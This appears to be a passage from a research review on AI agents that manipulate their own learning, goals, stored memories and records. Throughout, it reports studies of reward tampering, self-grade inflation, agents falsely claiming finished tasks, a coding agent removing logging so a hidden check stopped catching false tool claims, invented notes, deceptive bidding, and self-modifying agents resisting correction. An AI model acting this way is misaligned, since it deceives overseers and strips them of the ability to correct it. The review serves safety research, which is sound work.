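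### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An agent can manipulate what it learns without changing its expected beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it gets the reward if it loses. Either way, there is an even chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

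*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) describes an AI that learns its goal by asking people. The AI could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one of two answers. If the AI had thought the two answers equally likely, its expected belief wouldn't change.

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong had proposed a stricter rule: the agent's expected later belief must equal its present belief, both overall and given any particular fact. This seems to rule out the rewiring robot. Given that people would have said "cake" when left alone, the AI should now think cake is probably right, but after the rewiring it would be as likely to believe the opposite. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that follows the stricter rule, and he thought the rule might be too strong to be useful.

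Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property than unriggability. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the probability that each goal is right depends only on the environment, and the agent learns about its goal only by finding out which environment it is in. For example, if the child knows that her parents agree, she can learn what both think by asking either one.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose the child thinks all four combinations of her parents' answers are equally likely. Whichever parent she asks, she has an even chance of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But if her parents disagree, her goal depends on whom she asks rather than on any fact she could discover, so the process is influenceable.

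They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour. This result offers limited reassurance because the counterpart may involve strange goals. In the child's case, if both parents would say "banker", the right goal in their construction is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. The chess agent still loses on purpose, even though it also has such a counterpart.

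An agent may also be able to change what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes work on recommender systems that gain by shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system's policy may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. This resembles Everitt and Hutter's constraint but protects the person's beliefs instead of the agent's.

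### Specifying what feedback means

The most direct uninfluenceable design treats the intended goal as an unknown fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. The 2021 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper on reward tampering finds that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to influence the feedback except to make it more informative. This incentive could still cause harm, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogated people about their preferences.

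The main weakness of this design is that the designer has to specify how likely each piece of feedback would be under each goal. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the true goal. In the bridge example, the designer would have to supply the manager's rates of nine in ten and six in ten. If she wrongly assumed that he was always right, a consistent Bayesian agent would have no special reason to seek him out or avoid him. It would expect to score 5.5 by asking him, but would get 4.7.

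One proposal is to assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, and to work out the probabilities from that. But that assumption doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. A wrong assumption can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Testing each plan for a shift in expected beliefs has a different drawback, which Everitt and Hutter warn about in their 2018 report: sometimes no plan may pass. Suppose the bridge agent's planner has read a memo showing that the clerk will say "safety", but the component that learns the goal hasn't. The planner foresees that asking the clerk will raise that component's belief that the goal is safety from 0.5 to 1, so the plan to ask fails the test even though the question is honest.

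Another option is to make the agent indifferent to the answer. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to do this. In a version from Armstrong's 2015 paper, the agent receives compensation when its goal changes. If the bridge agent expects 10 from pursuing traffic and the clerk switches it to safety, from which it expects 1, it gets an extra 9. It then has no reason to avoid or consult the clerk. Until the switch, it would also sacrifice any amount of safety for a slight improvement in traffic.

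### Feedback under a safe policy

Armstrong and colleagues show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on the feedback the agent would have received if it had behaved differently. Suppose a designer tells an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can put in a goal of its own. If she instead tells it to pursue the goal somebody would have put in the envelope if she had never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by putting in its own.

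To use this method, the designer chooses a safe policy, such as asking the clerk and waiting. The agent predicts what feedback people would have given if it had followed that policy, infers a goal from this feedback, and uses the goal to score the plans it is considering. The designer doesn't have to specify how feedback relates to goals in the way that direct learning requires. If people give feedback in much the same way in the real and imagined cases, the agent can learn from experience to predict the imagined feedback.

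Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid based on the child's choice. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and it lost 0.1 for each step. The father stood closer to the starting point than the mother. The safe policy was to walk to the mother, whose answer the researchers treated as correct.

| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual learner |
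|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. In the second, the ordinary learner avoids an answer that would lower its score. The third result depends on the researchers' choice to treat the mother's answer as correct, since nothing in the ordinary learner's design favours her over the father.

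The counterfactual method relies heavily on the safe policy. If that policy would never have produced feedback on some question, the agent can't learn the answer by asking, because it learns only from the imagined feedback. It may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the bridge agent closes every bridge in the city and the clerk orders it to stop. She would not have given that order if the agent had asked its question and waited, so the order doesn't affect the goal it infers.

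Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a more general conflict, because a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. In the 2021 paper, Everitt, Hutter and their colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but, like the TI-ignoring agents described earlier, doesn't resist changes to that process. The designers can then replace the process with one that simply gives the agent a goal.

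## Agents whose stored memory and program can be rewritten

An agent that tapes a picture over its camera knows where the picture came from if its memory is intact. Orseau and Ring asked what happens when the agent's environment can rewrite that memory, and whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect the change.

### Forged histories

The agent can check its record in one way if its decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action. It can go through the record and work out what it would have done at each step. If the record shows a different action, the record is false.

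Suppose the bridge agent always inspects the girder first, closes the bridge if it sees a crack, and opens it otherwise. It saw a crack and closed the bridge. A later session might find any of these records.

| What the record says | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|
| Inspected, saw a crack, closed the bridge (true) | Yes |
| Inspected, saw a sound girder, closed the bridge | No |
| Inspected, saw a sound girder, opened the bridge | Yes |
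| Inspected, saw a sound girder | Yes |

The check detects a forger who changes only the record of what the agent saw, but not one who also changes the record of what the agent did or deletes everything after the altered observation.

Orseau and Ring use deletion to prove that an agent can miss any number of forgeries. For example, a forger might let the record grow by four entries, delete the last two, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. After 100 steps, the record has 50 entries and the forger has changed 25 observations, but every action in the record is one the agent would have taken.

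A reliable clock would reveal missing entries. The forger would then have to fill the gaps with actions the agent would have chosen, which means predicting the agent. Orseau and Ring argue that the forger can do this without limit to agents that seek reward or correct predictions, because in some environments these agents settle into predictable habits. They think a knowledge-seeking agent is too unpredictable for an environment to deceive more than a finite number of times, though they don't fully prove this.

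None of this helps much if the agent itself forges the record. Monday's session can run the same decision rule as Friday's, so it can write down exactly the actions Friday's session would expect to find.

Acting at random makes an agent harder to predict but weakens the check, because the agent can no longer be certain what it would have done. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its history. Randomness can still help when memory is unreliable, as it did for the forgetful driver. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same contents whenever it repeats a certain action, and rewards it only for doing something else. A deterministic agent reads the same memory, repeats the action and never earns anything. If there are two actions, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them earns the reward about half the time.

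An agent that knows its memory may be false can ask how likely each possible world is to have produced its current memory. The answer depends on what the agent did earlier, which depends on what its memory contained then, and so on. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by giving equal weight to every sequence of past actions of the same length. They suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

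The check also fails if the agent's program may have changed, because an action that looks wrong now may be what an older version would have done.

### Three ways to value a change of program

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their own decision rule or utility function at any step. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can give itself a utility function that returns the highest score whatever happens on the board.

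Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and whether it foresees how the change will affect its behaviour. Suppose the bridge agent could similarly install a utility function that always returns 10 before it looks at Monday's photographs. Friday's session would then have no reason to prefer one action to another and might decide by tossing a coin, which is worth −6 on average by the original payoffs.

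| How the agent values the change | Utility function it uses | Whose decisions it predicts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it installs the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have on Friday | Either version's | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self's | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its changed self's | 8 | −6 |

A hedonistic agent replaces its goal. It may then not care about being switched off, or, like the reward agent with a delusion box, it may care only about surviving to keep getting a perfect score.

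An ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, because it assumes it will keep acting as it does now. It might therefore install the new goal by accident, or damage its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues think designers who treat an agent as separate from its world will typically build ignorant agents.

Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. The proof assumes that the agent's first program makes the best possible choice by its own utility function. Installing a successor that would act worse after some possible observation cannot be the best choice, because the agent would do better by keeping its current program. Any successor it installs must therefore act equally well, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's successor. Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its utility function assumed that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt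 and colleagues show that the agent makes only harmless changes even if it settles ties arbitrarily.

Hedonistic valuation resembles future-belief scoring because both score a plan from the later self's point of view. But a hedonistic agent can keep its beliefs accurate. For example, in Friday's session the agent may know that the bridge has collapsed and still give the collapse a 10.

Realistic valuation, like present-belief scoring, also discourages some changes to beliefs, such as rewriting the bridge agent's program to treat every crack as rust.

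The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. It assumes that the agent knows what each change would do and that the rest of the world doesn't respond to the program itself. The second assumption fails in Kavka's toxin puzzle. The guarantee also doesn't stop the chess agent from tampering with the program that reports its results.

Like the TI-considering agents described earlier, a realistic agent may resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It may even stop itself from learning. Designers often make an agent occasionally try actions that look unpromising, in case its model of the world is wrong. If the agent expects these trials to do more harm than good, it has a reason to remove the part of its program that requires them, and it may then never discover its mistakes.

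### When the agent chooses slightly badly

The 2016 proof assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that even a small departure from this can eventually be disastrous.

Suppose an agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the previous one, so its total is at most 10. It always picks a plan whose total, judged from the first step, is within 0.01 of the best. One such plan is to score 1 for 66 steps and then install a program that scores 0 forever. Installing the program lowers the total by less than 0.01 when judged from the first step, because the agent gives so little weight to steps that far away, but by the full 10 when judged from step 67.

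More generally, let ε be the largest loss the agent may accept at the start, and γ the factor by which it discounts each further step. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. Since this can't exceed ε, the expected loss at step t is at most

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent could score. With the numbers above, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps until it reaches 10. An agent that couldn't change its program and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation would never lose more than 0.01.

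Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that plan perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs. The table uses the same γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01.

| What is imperfect | Upper limit on the loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of plan, with self-modification | min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)) | 0.01 at first, 10 by step 67 |
| Utility at each step, wrong by up to ε | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 |
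| Probabilities of the next observation, wrong by up to ε | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |

Wrong goals and beliefs cause a larger loss at first, but the limit on the loss doesn't rise over time, and the ability to self-modify doesn't raise it either. A perfect planner never installs a program it considers worse, so its errors don't build on each other. The same is true of an agent that is too impatient, though its loss can be very large. If the right discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, the formula gives a limit of about 87 out of a possible 100.

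So an agent with no motive to deceive itself can still end up with a bad belief-updating routine if it is slightly careless about changes whose harm lies far in the future. These are worst cases, however. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. The decline also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. This may well include its designers, who often add discounting just to make planning manageable.

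### Language models that write their own training data

Language models can already make some changes of this kind. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write the material that it then learns from. Their method, called SEAL, has an inner step that updates the weights and an outer loop that rewards useful updates:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. This list is called a self-edit.
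2. The researchers fine-tune the model on the list, which means training it a little further. They store the changes in a small set of added weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers compare several self-edits for each passage and reward the one that improves the answers most.
5. They train the model to write more self-edits like the rewarded ones.

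The self-edit influences what the model later treats as true. The model can't look anything up in step 3, so it may repeat a false statement it wrote in step 1, with no record of where the statement came from.

The main experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and took its passages and questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

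| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary a few example puzzles and which training settings to use. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. Settings chosen by people reached 100%, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

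#### Whether the loop rewards false beliefs

SEAL's loop does not directly reward inaccuracy. The questions and correct answers come from outside the model, so a false statement lowers the reward if it leads to a wrong answer.

But the reward covers only the questions asked. Suppose a passage describes how engineers found a crack in a girder in 2019 and replaced the girder in 2021, and the model's self-edit includes "the girder is cracked". If the only question is about the year of the replacement, this error doesn't lower the reward. The loop also doesn't penalize damage to the model's other knowledge. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

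Later work gives the model more choices. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model also proposes templates for its training data, and a self-edit earns a reward only if it improves the model's answers to SQuAD questions. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the model chooses which of its layers to update for each passage in a stream. The researchers then test the model on earlier passages as well as the new one, which can reveal forgetting that SEAL's reward does not measure.

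The incentive could change if the model also supplied the answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write its own test questions while it can still see the passage, so that the method would work on texts that come without questions. If the model misread the passage, it could write the same mistake into both the self-edit and the answer key, and the updated model would earn a reward for repeating it. If training also shaped how the model wrote its questions, it could favour easy questions over ones that test knowledge of the passage.

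Training on self-written data can also change more than anyone intended. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared several models before and after they trained on data they had generated. All became less safe, and their safety declined further as training continued. *SEABench* (2026) objects that such before-and-after comparisons don't show which failures the self-changes caused and which arose by chance or for other reasons.

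### How far self-edits shift behaviour

Running an agent's old and new versions on the same tasks is one way to find out what a change did. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 27 billion parameters that does household tasks in a text simulation. The agent alternates between "days" of work and "nights" when it studies its record and tries changes to its weights. It found that about a third of its practice steps achieved nothing because it kept reasoning until it hit the length limit without choosing an action. It changed one block of weights to reduce this.

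On tasks it had not practised, the edited agent completed 45.2% of attempts, compared with 41.6% for the original. The share of steps without an action fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. The net gain in completed attempts was modest, but 27.4% of outcomes changed when both versions attempted the same task with the same random seed: 15.5% went from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. Some of these reversals may mean little, since a small difference in one reply can change the rest of an attempt.

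The agent kept a change on only one of the four nights. On the last night, its own small tests suggested an improvement, but 256 reserved practice tasks did not confirm it, so the agent withdrew the change. A smaller agent with 9 billion parameters edited itself without running any tests, and its edit failed the same kind of check. The reserved tasks protect the agent from believing its edit is better than it is, because the simulation determines whether the agent completed them.

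#### Rewriting the instructions

Agents can also change themselves by editing the instructions they read at the start of every conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 edit their instructions repeatedly and decide when to stop, across 54 runs. Two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. The models also differed in how critically they treated their own drafts, with Claude Opus 4.5 discarding 72% of them and GPT-4o discarding 4%.

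Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions. In GPT-4o's runs of this type, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new, although the length stayed roughly the same. At version 50, the model described its revision as a "significant improvement", but it had mostly swapped adjectives and headings, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' instructions. Stroganov measured only the text of the instructions, so this shows that the stated values were stable, but not that the models' behaviour was.

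#### Undoing an edit

Restoring an agent's old instructions may not restore its old behaviour if it has stored memories in the meantime. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's description of itself from careful to decisive. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

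A second model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five difficult tasks. The average rating was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the description. Therefore, 68% of the shift remained, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0).

This doesn't show that the edit itself had a lasting effect. The users' preferences alone might have made the agent more decisive, and Tallam didn't test an agent that had met the same users under its original description.

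A follow-up with two other models and ten tasks measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's, instead of using the rating. The share that remained was 0.78 for one model and 0.80 for the other. But the memories in this test were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, so they did not reflect the edited description. Tallam acknowledges that the result may show only that adding text to a model's context changes its answers. The added entries were short, and after the restoration one model's answers averaged 575 characters, compared with 1,580 for the original agent.

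## What language-model agents do with records they write themselves

Suppose the bridge agent's notes list a cracked girder as sound. The agent may have gained something by writing this, or it may have made an honest mistake. The cleanest test to help tell these apart holds the agent's information fixed, varies only what it gains from a false record, and checks whether errors become more common when the gain is larger.

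### When a model's own grade sets its reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* comes closest to this test. The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three ways of setting the reward.

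| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The researchers measured grade inflation, the average grade the model gave itself minus its average accuracy. On summarization, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. The self-grading prompt was the same in both conditions, so the difference of 0.37 comes from linking the grade to the reward. The remaining 0.55 is overconfidence that didn't increase the model's reward.

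Part of the difference comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades. When Llama set its own reward, it nearly stopped doing the task. Its accuracy was about 0.05, while its reward was about 0.95. With an outside reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. These accuracies look low partly because of the outside measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even good summaries usually score well below 1. This scoring method raises the inflation figures in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

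Grade inflation was smaller where answers were easier to check. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade had no effect, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can overstate its success and still do the task.

The model can always give itself a grade of 1 and receive a reward of 1, much as Ring and Orseau's reward agent can always use the delusion box to get full reward. If honest grading gives the model a reward of 0.2 per round, it receives 0.8 less per round than it could by inflating its grades.

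Nobody in this experiment relies on the grade afterwards, so the models falsified a record for reward but did not mislead their own later sessions. Both models are small and old by current standards. The researchers warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't determine its reward, for example if it expects them to affect whether its developers deploy it.

### Scores stored with memories

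An inflated grade can do more harm if the agent stores it and uses it later. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by keeping a file of past tasks while their weights stay fixed. The agent answers a question, grades its answer without seeing the correct one, and stores the question, answer and grade. It then retrieves some of these entries to use as examples when it answers new questions.

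The researchers first built such files from factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not check correctness in exactly the same way for each.

If the agent retrieves highly graded entries more often, inflated grades can make it retrieve more wrong answers. Suppose 20 of 100 entries are wrong, and the agent retrieves each entry with a probability proportional to e^(grade/0.5). If wrong entries have a grade of 0 and correct ones a grade of 1, about 3% of the entries it retrieves are wrong. If all entries have a grade of 1, 20% are wrong. Inflation doesn't change what an agent retrieves if it ignores grades when retrieving, but the agent may still trust wrong entries more when it sees their high grades.

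#### Which corrections worked

Asadolahi and colleagues tried to correct the grades in the file that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. They measured success by the correlation between an entry's grade and whether its answer was correct. This correlation started at 0.22.

| Correction | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rescaling all the grades by one formula | 0.22 |
| Regrading by GPT-5.4-nano | 0.06 |
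| Regrading by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 |
| Regrading by GPT-5.4 | 0.32 |
| Averaging the three regraders | 0.27 |
| Checking the answers against retrieved evidence | 0.81 |
| Using the correct answers | 0.97 |

Rescaling fails because it always gives two entries with the same grade the same new grade, even if only one is correct. The larger regraders tended to overrate the same entries that Claude had overrated, so moving the grades towards theirs left much of the error. Even when all three regraders agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Retrieved evidence worked much better because its errors were mostly unrelated to Claude's.

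The researchers then tested a complete agent on 1,534 database questions from a benchmark called BIRD. The agent answered 52.4% correctly with no memory and an average of 54.0% with self-graded memory. A third version reached 56.9% by lowering the grade of any stored query that crashed, returned nothing, or contained a name that wasn't in the question. Inflated grades had therefore eliminated more than half of the improvement that memory could have provided.

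Measurements from these runs show how the errors build on each other:

1. With no wrong entries in its trusted memory, the agent would get about 32% of questions wrong.
2. It approves 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones, so about 28% of the entries it trusts would be wrong.
3. Wrong entries lead to more mistakes. When the share of trusted but wrong entries rises by 10 percentage points, the error rate rises by about 3.8 points.
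4. The extra mistakes add more wrong entries to the memory. By the researchers' formula, the process settles when 45% of trusted entries are wrong.

The share they observed was 42%, much closer to 45% than to the 28% expected without feedback.

The agent gets no reward for a high grade, and no training pushes its grades upward during these runs. Its leniency is more like the overconfidence that remained in the earlier experiment when the grade did not affect reward.

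### Training agents to manage their memories

Reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to write whatever memories lead to high reward. If the reward depends on doing the task, accurate memories usually help, but the reward may not show which memory was wrong.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to edit its own memory. When the model was rewarded for the overall result without any ranking of individual edits, it improved at first, then became unstable, and its reward dropped sharply. When training also ranked possible edits by a checker's scores, the reward stayed high. The paper also gives examples of mistakes by existing memory agents. Mem1 stored the opposite of what it had read, and MemAgent treated examples of commands as things the user had done. Neither agent had anything obvious to gain from its mistake, and because the examples were selected, they don't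 show how often such mistakes happen.

Training can also store an agent's mistakes in its weights. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), researchers extracted false facts that models had written while reasoning during reinforcement learning, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Training made the models much more likely to choose these false facts, while their recall of facts they hadn't generated barely changed. The effect was just as strong for false facts that a model had later retracted.

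Training of this kind rewards a chain of reasoning based on its final answer. If the bridge agent invents a past repair while reasoning towards a correct decision, the reward may reinforce both the invention and the decision. The agent would then come to believe in a repair that never happened, even though this belief did not earn the reward.

### Agents that falsified logs or notes

A few documented cases look more like deliberate falsification. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. The researchers scored each version and asked the agent to fix a fault that made it claim to have used tools it hadn't. The software inserted markers whenever the agent used a tool, and a hidden check looked for imitations of these markers in the model's own text. One version removed the code that logged the markers, although it had been told not to change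 them. The check no longer caught the false claims, so this version scored well without fixing the fault.

The agent may not have been trying to defeat the check. It couldn't see the checking code, and its new version includes the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". It may have been redesigning the log for other reasons, and the scoring would have favoured the change whatever the motive. The case comes from a single line of versions, and the researchers do not report how often such changes occurred.

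If an agent's transcript shows that it noticed a tool's failure but reported success, auditors can rule out an honest mistake. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes this behavior from inventing both the tool call and its result. The transcript still may not show whether the agent would have reported the failure if it had nothing to gain by hiding it.

False reports also occur outside benchmarks. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six agents that ran continuously in a laboratory in February 2026. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and could edit any of their files, including their memories and operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task it hadn't finished.

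One agent, Ash, had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret. It reset its local email account instead, with permission from the person who had shared the secret. It lost access to its mail as a result, and it didn't properly check that the secret was gone. If an agent copies an unverified report that a secret is gone into its daily log, a later session may rely on it. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, so they did not estimate their frequency.

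In 2025, an agent recorded an invented meeting in its notes. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with a tool for keeping notes (Willison, *Project Vend*). According to The Decoder, the agent told customers that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It later explained this as an April Fool's prank and described the invented meeting, which was with security. The invention excused its earlier behaviour, much as people's flattering memories protect their view of themselves. But language models also invent details that excuse nothing, so this one case is weak evidence that the agent was motivated to excuse itself.

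#### Agents that fail to recognize their own lies

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for self-deception in agents that compete for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents, each with private information about its own abilities, bid for a client's work. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions, with no particular guidance, with honesty as a goal, or with deception as a goal. The researchers then compared the agents' judgments of their own honesty with those of an auditor, GPT-4o, which could see the private information.

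Agents given no guidance or an honest goal recognized all of their own deception that the auditor had found. When given deception as a goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 67% of its own deception and Qwen3-Max recognized 70%, and neither model reported deception it had not committed.

Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception, but the benefit of winning was the same whichever goal the agents had. Agents with no guidance also lied often to win contracts, but still recognized their lies. The deceptive goal may instead have changed what the agents counted as a lie, since some described misleading tactics as strategically necessary. An agent that aims to mislead might also mislead the researchers who question it.

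### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Agents also corrupt their notes when an accurate note would serve them better. Many agents condense their experience into general lessons and rewrite these lessons after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, all of which it could solve without notes. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles and update them after each one. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of the puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the main text and graphs show that this is the share it solved.)

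When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same as when it updated the lessons one puzzle at a time, so the one-at-a-time updates caused the drop in performance.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without notes. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved might explain a small fall from the starting figure, but not the further fall between the first pass and the tenth.

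Newer models have the same problem when they control their own notes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by agents that could read, revise and delete their notes.

| Model | Without notes | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting level.

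Rewriting tends to remove the details that make a lesson useful. For example, in a web article about the work, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang describes a puzzle in which the solver must recolour the largest object. The first version of the lesson mentions size. After 50 rounds, it refers only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't tell the solver what to measure. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so a lost detail is unlikely to return unless the agent goes back to the original solution.

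The agents also combined lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. *The Memory Trap* (2026) similarly argues that a note that starts out accurate can keep a procedure but lose the conditions that limited it. For example, the bridge agent might shorten "safe for lorries under 20 tonnes" to "safe for lorries" just to save space.

Keeping the original records avoids much of this damage. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping raw solutions and condensing them, the agents mostly kept the solutions and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything.

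### Invented explanations for failure

An agent may also write a false note because it doesn't know why it failed. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied logs from Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a short diagnosis after each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The agent used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to do household tasks in a text simulation. Fifty tasks took more than one attempt. In 16 of these, at least half of the later diagnoses were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 diagnoses named the object the task was about.

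In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation repeated the correct instructions before each attempt.

To find out whether the diagnoses caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues erased the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try, after previously needing seven and eight attempts. It still failed the other 14, so the bad diagnoses were not the only obstacle. A later model, GPT-4o mini, named the correct object in all 142 of its diagnoses but solved only two tasks.

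Dixit and colleagues blame the repeated diagnoses on feedback that shows only whether an attempt succeeded, because the agent then has to guess what went wrong. Repeated diagnoses affected 55 of 67 cases in an online shopping task with such feedback, but only 4 of 23 in a programming task where failed tests showed what was wrong. The two tasks differ in other ways, but listing the exact actions that had failed also reduced repetition in the household tasks.

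A false explanation can hold back an agent that would otherwise do well. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a building game had noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased this belief from its memory file, so an agent trying to raise its score would not have written the note.

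### Lessons drawn from bad luck

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even if it knows exactly what happened. Nakayashiki (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026) created 256 simulated jobs, each with two tools that did the same thing. One tool had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%. In the main case, an agent had sensibly used the better tool, but the tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run.

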